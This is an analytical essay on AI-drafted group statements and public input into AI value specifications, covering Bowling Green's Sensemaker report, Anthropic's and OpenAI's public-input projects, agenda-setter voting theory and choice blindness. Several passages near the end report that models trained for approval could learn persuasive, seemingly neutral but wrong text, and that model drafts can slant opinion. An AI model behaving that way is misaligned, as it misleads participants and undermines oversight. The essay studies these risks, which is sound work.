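One of the largest consultations of this kind took place in early 2025 in Warren County, Kentucky, where leaders were planning for a population of up to 200,000 by 2050. Government Technology reports that 100 community leaders first met to outline long-term goals for the county and its main city, Bowling Green. A local strategy firm, Innovation Engine, then helped them find a way to consult everyone else online. The website, called What Could BG Be?, asked residents what they wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. According to StateScoop, their answers covered eight areas, including housing, education and economic development.

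The voting ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that nearly 8,000 people, about one in ten Bowling Green residents, posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. That is an average of over 125 votes each, roughly four times the median in Gelauff's collection. There were about half as many ideas as participants, so around half of the participants or more must have voted without posting an idea. The average idea drew about 250 votes, so only around 3 per cent of participants voted on it.

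After the voting closed, a tool called Sensemaker grouped the ideas by theme, picked out the most prominent, measured how much agreement each had attracted, and wrote a report. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had built the tool on Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts the tool's average saving at 28 days of work. Sensemaker's report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and Innovation Engine worked on its presentation with data-visualisation engineers at a company called Polygraph. According to a footnote in a version on Polygraph's site, AI categorised the ideas and then generated the summary; the footnote doesn't mention a human editor.

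The process showed some of the residents' views clearly. More than 80 per cent of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, a figure that Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, singled out to the Bowling Green Daily News. That figure came from the votes themselves, so it didn't depend on what the model had written about them.

The report's prose is harder to check. Its healthcare summary lists access to specialists, better facilities, prevention, and help with addiction as the main topics, with quality and affordability as further themes. A reader can't tell from this how many people wanted each, or whether anyone objected. The summary on inclusion mentions support for integrating immigrants and refugees, which could mean that most voters favoured it or only that many ideas were about it. The report gives levels of agreement for ideas, so a reader could look further, but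 residents never voted on whether these were the right themes or whether the summaries described them fairly.

Google Cloud also says that 83 per cent of local residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. This is an encouraging sign of perceived legitimacy, but Google Cloud supplied the technology. People can also expect a report to improve a plan without checking whether it describes their own views.

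Officials treated the results as advice. The county's BG 2050 initiative brought community leaders together to identify shared priorities and recommend projects, and Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) followed that April. Planners also had to interpret the results again before using them in the area's comprehensive plan, because the popular ideas were not organized into policies and budgets. They combined the voting data with the deliberations of working groups. A resident's idea therefore went through a language model and then at least one committee before it could become a policy.

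This may still have been a large improvement on what came before. Gorman told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting on such topics draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. The online consultation drew a much broader group of nearly 8,000, though they were volunteers and may have differed from neighbours who did not take part.

A national project that grew out of Bowling Green tried to address that problem. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, launched We the People in September 2025 with around 2,500 Americans, including five from every congressional district. In PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen says the organisers chose participants at random and made the national sample representative by gender, age, race, party and education. Random selection makes the votes better evidence about the whole public, but it doesn't by itself show that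 a model's summary of those votes is right.

Other organisers have used Polis results to start a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation in lawmaking. Participants in the online stage fell into five opinion groups. At a separate workshop, moderators showed people the results and invited members of different groups to explain their reasoning. In Austria, five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants ran alongside a national climate assembly that met over six weekends in 2022. In both cases, people could question an interpretation of the votes face to face, which residents can't easily do when they read a finished web report.

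### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies have used similar methods to ask the public what values AI models should follow. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a list makes democratic debate easier because the public can read and dispute it, whereas outsiders could not inspect the thousands of individual judgments by paid workers that older training methods relied on.

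In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for how an AI model should behave. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis to vote on statements and add their own. The researchers used the results to write a "public constitution", trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

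Before training the model on the popular statements, the researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements, and left out those without enough support across the opinion groups. They also reworded the statements, because most described what an AI should do and the training method required instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, the idea that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities became an instruction to choose the response that is most understanding of them and most accessible to them.

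That change alters what the principle requires, though most people who agreed with the original would probably accept the result. A person who says that AI should be accessible may be thinking of screen readers and plain layouts, which a choice between two written answers can barely affect. Merging statements takes even more judgment, because two similar statements often differ in a qualification that mattered to the people who voted for one of them. The participants did not vote on the finished constitution, so they couldn't confirm that the researchers had kept their meaning.

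In this experiment, public input didn't make the model perform worse, at least for a short list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public model's performance as equivalent or even superior to the standard model's. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

Anthropic also acted on accessibility outside the experiment. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The public had raised the point and shown that it had broad support, but the decision was Anthropic's, and participants would have had no way to insist if the company had left the principle out.

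Anthropic has kept that control. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a much longer document describing the company's own vision for its model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects that the company had already shown public participation to be feasible, and that its seriousness in writing the new text can't replace democratic authorisation. The criticism has some force, but the 2023 experiment wouldn't have supplied that authorisation either. It consulted 1,000 people in one country about a model people use worldwide, and the researchers, not the participants, settled the final wording.

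Anthropic later used an AI interviewer for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, asking Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes, fears and experience of AI. Interviews like these can reveal concerns that a vote on ready-made statements would miss, but people describing their hopes for AI don't have to decide whether to accept a rule.

### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

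OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. The researchers wanted to compare public views with the company's Model Spec, but they had participants judge answers to prompts rather than read the Spec or vote on rules. They chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed four possible answers to each. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored criteria that the researchers had prepared, and wrote criteria of their own.

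Asking people to rank example answers makes sense because the Model Spec is long, and a person may have a clearer view about a particular answer than about an abstract rule. People can also see a rule's consequences in an example. But somebody then has to infer the rule from the examples, and many different rules can fit the same rankings. Someone who prefers the answer that includes a persuasive political speech might favour free expression in general, or might only think that this speech was harmless.

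To find where the public and the Model Spec diverged, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants' preferences matched the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The biggest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The figure might therefore overstate how closely people's preferences match the text.

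The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept the changes that brought the simulated rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would value a response to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response if the survey grew to a million people.

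OpenAI staff then weighed the results against safety policy, practical limits and risks that the survey couldn't show. The researchers revised the proposals throughout these internal reviews. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's digest of OpenAI's post, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains nearly the same wording as the new text.

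No one can trace this clause back to a sentence that a participant wrote and others endorsed. Participants ranked answers to political prompts and gave reasons. Researchers or a model then inferred that the existing rule was unclear, somebody drafted a clearer one, and internal reviewers accepted it. The new clause may well reflect what most participants wanted. But hard cases will depend on the words "broad audience" and "exploit", which no participant had the chance to approve.

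OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that many participants supported: letting the model help with political messages tailored to particular audiences, and letting it write erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI's digest, OpenAI declined to allow tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale manipulation, and it postponed allowing erotica until it had better safeguards. The October version of the Spec still forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups.

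OpenAI's caution about political targeting is easy to defend. Participants had judged each answer separately, and a letter that seems harmless when one person requests it could do a lot of damage if a campaign generated ten million versions. The survey didn't cover that possibility. OpenAI could have presented this argument to the participants and asked them again, to see whether it changed their minds. Instead, the staff substituted their own judgment for the participants' on the questions where the two differed most.

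The researchers acknowledge that they did not check their final proposals with participants, and that an update process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. They also accept that the only way to know whether people support a general rule is to ask them about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists public input among the things that lead to changes, but staff from across the company still give final approval.

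### Putting the finished text to people

Asking people about a finished specification can be simple. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people about two constitutions generated by algorithms. One group of 51 read both constitutions in full, chose the one they preferred for themselves and the one they preferred for governing AI across the United States, and rated each for moral grounding, consensus and coherence. The other 50 each judged six individual principles. The survey was meant to compare the two algorithms, and its sample was too small to authorise either constitution, but participants did judge the actual wording. The first group's two choices also separated what people wanted for themselves from what they thought would suit the country, which rankings of chatbot answers don't do.

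A vote on the finished text would still not resolve what to do with disagreement, a problem both companies faced. Anthropic's researchers left divisive statements out of the public constitution, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants broadly shared, so a reader of either result would struggle to learn what people had disagreed about. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreements. People could then approve a text that marks a rule as contested, even if they dislike the rule.

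The same proposal would have citizens draft, test and revise the document repeatedly. In a computer simulation, the process still worked when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the smaller deliberative body had good intentions. That result depends on how the simulation represents bad faith and on who selects the deliberative body. It also does not show whether real people would keep coming back. In Gelauff's data, fewer than one in ten participants visited a Polis consultation a second time.

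The table compares the main cases with the Habermas Machine. In every case except the Habermas Machine, participants voted on material that somebody else later turned into the final text.

| Case | Who chose the question | Who drafted the final text | What participants voted on | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine experiments | A language model, with researchers vetting | A language model | Complete group statements | Participants |
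| Bowling Green, 2025 | County leaders and a local strategy firm | Sensemaker wrote the report; local leaders and planners wrote the plans | One another's ideas | County and city officials |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Researchers, from participants' statements | Single statements about AI behaviour | Researchers for the experiment; Anthropic for its commercial models |
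| OpenAI survey, 2025 | OpenAI researchers, who chose the prompts | Researchers and a reasoning model | Four possible answers to each prompt | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

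## How much does the drafter decide when others can only accept, rank or reject?

People's power to reject a draft limits the drafter only to the extent that they can accept the result of rejecting it. If that outcome is bad enough, they will approve a text that none of them would have written. Political economists worked this out for budget referendums in the 1970s, and much of their reasoning applies to machines that draft group statements.

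### The monopoly agenda setter

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which a single body, such as a school board, makes the only proposal. This body, called the agenda setter, decides what people vote on. If voters reject the proposal, they get a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. They can't hold out for a better offer, because nobody else may make one.

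Suppose five neighbours share a hall and must decide how many nights a month to allow parties. Their preferred numbers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to her own number. The caretaker, who has no vote, drafts the only proposal. He lives next door and wants as few parties as possible. The hall now has parties on nine nights a month, and that will continue if a majority rejects his proposal.

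The neighbour who wants 5 decides the outcome. The fallback of nine nights is four more than she wants, so she will accept a proposal as low as one night, which is four fewer. She likes 1 and 9 equally, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. The neighbours who want 2 and 4 also prefer 1 to 9, so the caretaker can propose one night and win by 3 to 2. If the fallback were 6, only one more than the middle neighbour wants, the lowest proposal that could pass would be 4. If it were 5, he couldn't lower the number at all. In general, if the middle voter wants m and the fallback is a higher number q, the lowest proposal that passes is 2m − q. The drafter therefore decides more when the fallback is worse for the middle voter.

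Four of the five neighbours prefer five nights to one, but two of those four approved one night because five was not on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal give a starker example, in which a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible proposes to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one that every voter considers too expensive.

In their model the law fixes the fallback, so the setter can't make it worse. An AI company that put a draft value specification to the public would probably control both the draft and the fallback, since rejecting the draft would leave the company's existing text in force. The Habermas Machine's last vote, between the first winner and the revision, has no fallback of this kind, so someone who dislikes both can only say so in her ratings. That does no harm in an experiment, but if a council adopted the winner as policy,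 the group would have no way to refuse it.

### Several drafts and rival authors

Offering several drafts reduces the drafter's power only if the drafts differ in substance. If the caretaker lets the neighbours rank proposals for one, two and three nights, three wins and he loses two nights. He loses nothing if all three drafts propose one night in different words. Tessler and colleagues say that the original Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its drafts diverse or representative, and only avoided exact repeats.

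The pool of drafts matters even when a minority can block some of them. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi and colleagues calculate how many random drafts a group needs to find one that no coalition can block under their proportional veto. Suppose that, to block a draft, a coalition of 40 per cent of the group must prefer more than 65 per cent of the possible drafts to it, instead of more than 60. By their formula, about 60 drafts will then include at least one that no coalition can block, with a probability of 95 per cent. The Habermas Machine writes 64 at each stage, which is encouraging. But the guarantee is relative to what the model tends to write. If nine in ten of its drafts are harsh on a minority, that minority can block the harshest and still end up with a harsh one.

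A rival drafter is a stronger check on the first. If a neighbour who likes parties could propose 8 nights against the caretaker's 1, she would win, because 8 is closer to 5. He would do better with 3, she would answer with 6, and the two proposals would move towards the middle. *Propose or Vote* (2025) studies a procedure in which everyone chooses whether to propose or to vote, and a draw picks two proposers if more than two people choose to propose. This procedure can produce the Condorcet winner, which here is 5 nights, but with an even number of people, more extreme proposals can also win.

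A test of HABERMOLT, in which users' agents write and rank competing statements, suggests that who writes the candidates can matter more than the chance to rank them. Low and colleagues had two language models judge how well different methods represented the participants in ten deliberations. The agents' winning statement beat one from a single model call in 62 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 per cent of the other's. When a central model wrote 15 candidates and the agents only ranked them, the figures fell to 24 and 36 per cent. The agents had written and ranked their own statements over weeks, which may explain part of the difference, and nobody asked the users how well the statements represented them.

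### Amendments and further rounds

A participant who has the right to amend can put her own words to the vote. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) tested this in bargaining over how to divide benefits. Allowing amendments led to a more equal division and longer delays, but the proposer still got more than the people who voted with her. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, a theoretical paper by Britz and Gersbach, finds longer delays and less equal outcomes than the standard model of amendments had predicted.

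A critique round gives people less than this, because the drafter decides what to do with each criticism. More rounds under the same drafter may not help either. Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that the setter wants C. If the fallback is B, the setter can propose A, which beats B, and then C, which beats A. This example assumes that voters don't look ahead, but looking ahead may not protect voters either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a setter who can keep making proposals gets their favourite outcome from any starting point, even when voters anticipate what the setter will do. The result holds for issues with enough dimensions, such as how to divide a budget, and most written statements have many more dimensions than a choice about the number of party nights.

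### Supermajorities, vetoes and the cost of refusing

The caretaker's power also depends on how many votes he needs. The table shows the lowest number of nights he can get.

| Fallback | Three of five votes | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nights | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 nights | 1 | 3 | No change |
| 6 nights | 4 | No change | No change |
| 5 nights | No change | No change | No change |

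A stricter approval rule shifts power from the drafter to whoever prefers the status quo. If the fallback is nine nights and all five neighbours must approve any change, the one who wants nine can block every alternative, against the wishes of the other four.

These figures assume that rejecting a proposal has no drawback beyond a return to the fallback. Suppose the fallback is six nights, but a rejection also means another month of meetings, which each neighbour dislikes as much as being two nights further from her ideal. The lowest number that can pass under majority rule then falls from 4 to 2. Letting neighbours return to the fallback without more meetings would undo the caretaker's two-night gain. People who have spent several evenings on a statement also lose something by rejecting it if they would then have nothing to show for their time.

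People who can veto a draft without penalty still can't put a better one on the ballot. In an experiment reported in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose the only proposal, and all three had to agree for it to pass. In one game, the groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so all three groups received less than they would have under the requested plan.

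In the final 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss always requested a plan that would benefit everybody, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only 6. When it also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, it did so in 31. The veto stopped every harmful offer but couldn't produce the agreements that would have benefited everybody. Part of the problem was the proposer's poor strategy, which the theory doesn't account for. In the game above, it ended up with 41 points, when a different plan would have given it 57 and left the others better off too. These were small games with one model in all three roles, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems, but the games do show that a record of votes is incomplete without a record of what people asked for.

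### When the drafter can predict the vote

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what voters want, but a real caretaker has to guess. If he knew only that the middle neighbour wanted between 5 and 6 nights, the lowest proposal sure to pass against a fallback of 9 would be 3. If he knew that she wanted exactly 5, he could propose 1. Someone with an agenda could similarly use the predictions of the Habermas Machine's reward model to find the statement closest to his own view that would still pass.

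Participants can exploit a drafter's methods too. Suppose the caretaker resigns and the neighbours let a program set the number by averaging what they say they want. The average is 5.2, but the neighbour who wants nine can raise it to nine by saying 28. If the program uses the median instead, exaggerating gets her nothing, because the middle number is still 5. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends the median for its resistance to this tactic, but also cites the general theorem that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

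It's hard to predict how an exaggerated opinion would affect the result when a language model blends five paragraphs, because the model doesn't compute an average or a median. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests that an extreme opinion might have extra influence on the Habermas Machine, although the critique round could correct some of it. Tessler and colleagues consider this an open problem and expect that some people might learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use.

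Even with honest participants and accurate predictions, many different texts can pass. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), three language models proposed agreements on topics such as climate change, and all three brought their users to consensus. ChatGPT's proposals stayed close to the users' initial positions, while those from Jamba and Mistral tended to be further away. The agreement users approved depended partly on which model the researchers had assigned them, and their approval doesn't show which agreement was the right one.

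A system's designers also influence the result by choosing its objective. Tessler and colleagues describe a predecessor of the Habermas Machine whose designers tried several objectives, from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Aiming for agreement is also a choice. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

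### Deliberate steering and unintended slant

A drafter's influence can be deliberate, like the caretaker's, or it can come from tendencies that a model acquired in training and that nobody chose. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found the second kind when they asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics. The models shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, even though they were told to preserve the original meaning. The researchers measured the shifts with automatic classifiers rather than human readers, and most of the models were small. But polishing a single post leaves much less room for slant than merging a whole group's views.

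The same researchers also traced a slant to a single instruction. The social network X has a feature that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts. When the researchers ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, most of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post, compared with 35 per cent for pro-choice posts. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed a line telling the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". Neither the audit nor the explanations can show whether whoever chose that instruction wanted this effect.

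In the charity experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a slant of this sort changed how groups allocated real money. Groups with an AI facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, depending on the facilitator's strategy. Agreement within the groups did not differ significantly, and participants preferred having the facilitator. The researchers think the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis, so the exact figures need confirmation. DeepMind's bias tests, described earlier, might have missed a slant this specific.

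### Does a reward for approval remove the problem?

Defenders of AI mediation can reasonably reply that the model is unlike an agenda setter such as the caretaker, who is a problem because he wants fewer parties. A model rewarded only for approval has no such goal and should look for whatever the neighbours like best. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) similarly describes its own mediator as contributing no independent political position. Defenders can also argue that if a draft is slanted anyway, published rules should expose the slant and competing drafts should beat it.

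How much the drafter decides depends on what counts as approval. With a fallback of nine nights, every proposal from three to eight nights wins the same four votes. A drafter rewarded only for votes has no reason to choose five over three or eight, so an accidental slant can determine which one it proposes. Rankings and ratings, which the Habermas Machine uses, narrow the range considerably. But people rank and rate whole paragraphs, and two paragraphs they like equally may differ on who should pay for a policy.

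Published rules are a safeguard against deliberate steering. Outsiders could find the line responsible for Grok's slant because X had released the instructions. Published rules are less useful against unintended slant. The models that altered people's posts were instructed to preserve the meaning, so anyone reading those instructions would have found nothing wrong with them.

Having drafts compete has a similar weakness if language models write all of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five different families leaned in largely the same direction on the same topics. A vote between their drafts might leave that shared slant in place. Including a draft by one of the participants would be a better test.

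### Bland statements

A drafter rewarded for approval can also succeed by leaving claims out. Suppose 95 per cent of people accept a claim. If everyone in the group must accept the statement, the chance that they all accept the claim is 77 per cent in a group of five and less than 1 per cent in a group of a hundred. Even if the goal is just to get the highest share of approvals, including the claim may lose the approval of five people in a hundred and gain nobody's. This is why Tessler and colleagues worry about using their method with very large groups.

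People may value content enough to prevent this, as the DeepMind experiments suggest, where longer statements got better ratings. But a model that can include details to suit five particular people has much less room to do so for a thousand.

HABERMOLT's results suggest that the risk is real. Low and colleagues had their two judges score how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The winners of the agents' rankings averaged 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, where 2 means a direction without specifics. Statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. Both judges thought that these statements represented people less well than the agents' winners did, but they disagreed about how much less. Against the same baseline, one judge favoured the specific statements in 26 per cent of clear verdicts and the agents' winners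 in 62 per cent, while the other favoured them in 87 and 93 per cent. Making statements more specific may therefore make them much less representative or only slightly less.

Designers can ask for more detail. The instructions in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) call for a single clear stance and a very high level of detail, and the software also rejects statements below a minimum length. These rules prevent empty text, but they can require details that the participants never agreed on. Ravi and colleagues give "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that could win wide support while saying little. If that is all the participants agreed on, a model instructed to be specific must pick the wage itself, and the participants can only accept or reject its figure. If the statement stays vague, the official who carries it out will pick the wage, and the participants may not get to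 vote on it at all.

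## Can participants tell whether a draft represents them?

A participant can tell from memory whether a group statement gets her own view wrong. But to check a claim that most of the group wants a lower speed limit, she has to know what the others think. To notice that the statement leaves out an objection several people raised, she has to know that they raised it, which she can't learn from the statement itself. The Habermas Machine's participants wrote in private, so even in a group of five they could check a statement only against their own opinions.

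Participants in a group of five could check a draft by reading one another's opinions, but this is impractical for a group of a thousand. At 65 words each, the average in DeepMind's experiments, a thousand opinions would take more than four hours to read. Participants who read only a sample can easily miss a minority's objection. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 residents object to closing a bus route, and the draft omits their objection. A participant who reads 20 opinions at random has a 54 per cent chance of missing all 30. The objectors can see that their point is absent, but each may assume that nobody else raised it. Even if all 30 vote against the draft, it can pass with 97 per cent approval.

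In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call judging whether a draft represents participants a scalable oversight problem, a term from AI safety research for the difficulty of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. They note that it is already hard to tell whether a statement condensing 1,000 opinions includes views that nobody expressed. People may then reward a model for statements that only look right. As one remedy, they discuss having a model criticise the draft, since Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critiques helped people spot more flaws in summaries. Participants would still have to rely on the critic to identify what was missing from the draft.

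### Which opinions summaries lose

Researchers who have everyone's opinions can check a draft against all of them, which participants can't do. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which found that models represented self-described minorities less well, describes one way to do this. Each of 4,500 people wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and rated a summary of other people's opinions. The researchers used the ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion, and then used that model to score summaries by 18 language models.

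On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought they were in a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than other people's, while the gap was about 0.02 on how AI is changing people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality.

The researchers also had software pick out unusual opinions. For example, one person liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI for help with fermenting kombucha. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked the same share of opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

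Summarising involves leaving out some unusual opinions, and a report on AI can omit a comment about kombucha without treating anyone unfairly. The scores are also imperfect. They correlated at about 0.48 with people's own ratings, and the small model may be worse at recognising an unusual opinion in a summary. But the gaps appeared with most of the language models, and giving the models more than about 100 opinions did not improve their summaries.

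There was less than 10 per cent overlap between the people who thought they were in a minority and those whose opinions the software found unusual. Some of the first group were just unsure what to think. Some mismatch was likely, because the software looked for unusual reasoning rather than unpopular conclusions. Still, the low overlap suggests that people are poor judges of how their views compare with everyone else's.

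A participant who can't read the other opinions may get her idea of them from the draft she is supposed to be checking. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit, cites evidence that AI summaries of online discussions can change what readers think the majority believes. It also cites research in which the reference summaries used for comparison left out perspectives too, so a better drafter may not be enough.

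*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) proposes extracting what a summary attributes to each speaker, which lets auditors distinguish omitting a speaker from attributing to her something she didn't say. A member of parliament could check this way whether a summary represents her own speech correctly, but in an anonymous consultation, nobody can check how the other participants are represented without access to the full record.

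A statement can also mislead people even if each finds her own view in it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* scores statements by whether each faction in a party recognises its position. It warns that a statement can score well by blending a minority's concerns into a single collective voice. Every faction might approve the text without voters learning what the factions disagree about.

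### How well people know their own answers

Experiments on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, suggest that participants will find it harder than expected to check a draft against their own views.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated broad moral principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now saw her mark beside the claim that it should be permitted.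 The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had chosen.

Participants noticed 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. About 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Three judges who didn't know the original answers agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who gave extreme answers noticed more reversals but still missed 31 per cent. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

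Some participants may have noticed a change and been too embarrassed to mention it, though the researchers gave them several chances. A quick mark on a scale also may not capture what someone really thinks. Later experiments addressed this by looking for lasting effects. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, participants in one follow-up corrected only half of the altered political answers. The researchers then had people rate the same issues again, and concluded that answers in such experiments are not simply random. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg reports studies close to real elections and finds that inventing reasons for an altered answer is important in changing people's attitudes.

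Approving a group statement differs from these experiments in two ways. The people in the park had just filled in the form themselves and had no reason to suspect it, whereas participants who know that a machine wrote a draft can read it more critically. But a draft is more likely to soften someone's view or drop a condition than to reverse the view, and those changes are easier to miss. Researchers could measure how often participants miss them by putting a known error of this kind into some drafts and counting how many participants object.

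Choice blindness also makes it harder to interpret DeepMind's finding that participants often thought the final statement expressed their view better than their own paragraph did. Some had probably clarified their thinking, but others may have mistaken a slightly different view for the one they had held all along.

### Agreeable raters and polished text

Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. This tendency can't fully explain choice blindness, because people in the park also accepted reversed statements that they appeared to have disagreed with. But it can inflate approval of a group statement. Suppose 80 per cent of a group approve the statement a machine wrote for them, and 65 per cent would also approve one it wrote for another group on the same question. Then at most 15 points of the approval reflect anything specific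 to this group. Rankings avoid part of the problem, since nobody can rank every draft first, but they show only which draft people prefer.

People can also approve a statement because it is well written, even if it doesn't represent them. DeepMind's outside panel found the machine's statements clearer than the mediators' but not significantly fairer. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) expect this risk to grow. A model trained to earn high ratings could learn to write text that is persuasive, seemingly neutral and wrong. A more capable model could also find impressive evidence for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder to spot.

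Participants may also trust a machine because they think it is neutral. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern about the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science* (2025), they argue that trust in the system may come from misunderstanding its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its designers tuned the model. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different voting procedures "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs".

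Cohen and Kugelberg are right about procedures. In the voting-age example, the same rankings gave draft A under the Schulze method and draft B under the veto standard, and a participant who sees A has no way of knowing that another rule would have given her B. It is less clear that participants trust the machine because they overlook such choices, and Cohen and Kugelberg call for more research on this. The outside panel saw less of the writer's own opinion in the machine's statements, which fits their suspicion, but those statements may in fact have contained less of it.

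Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. But they see an explicit voting rule as an advantage, because designers can adjust it openly, for instance to give minorities more weight. They also note that people sometimes distrust algorithms even when the results are better, which would lower approval rather than raise it. Researchers could compare the two effects by explaining the machine's design choices to half of the participants before they rate its statements.

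### AI writers on Community Notes

On the social network X, people supervise machine drafters on a large scale. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. AI programs have been writing notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them.

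Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method that X uses to find such agreement, often called bridging. In the version that Li and colleagues give, the software tries to explain each rating of a note n by a user u as a sum:

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(u) is how generous this rater is. The i(u) term corrects for agreement bias, since approval from someone who approves of nearly everything adds little to a note's score. The factors f(u) and f(n) represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness score, i(n), is what remains after accounting for the other terms.

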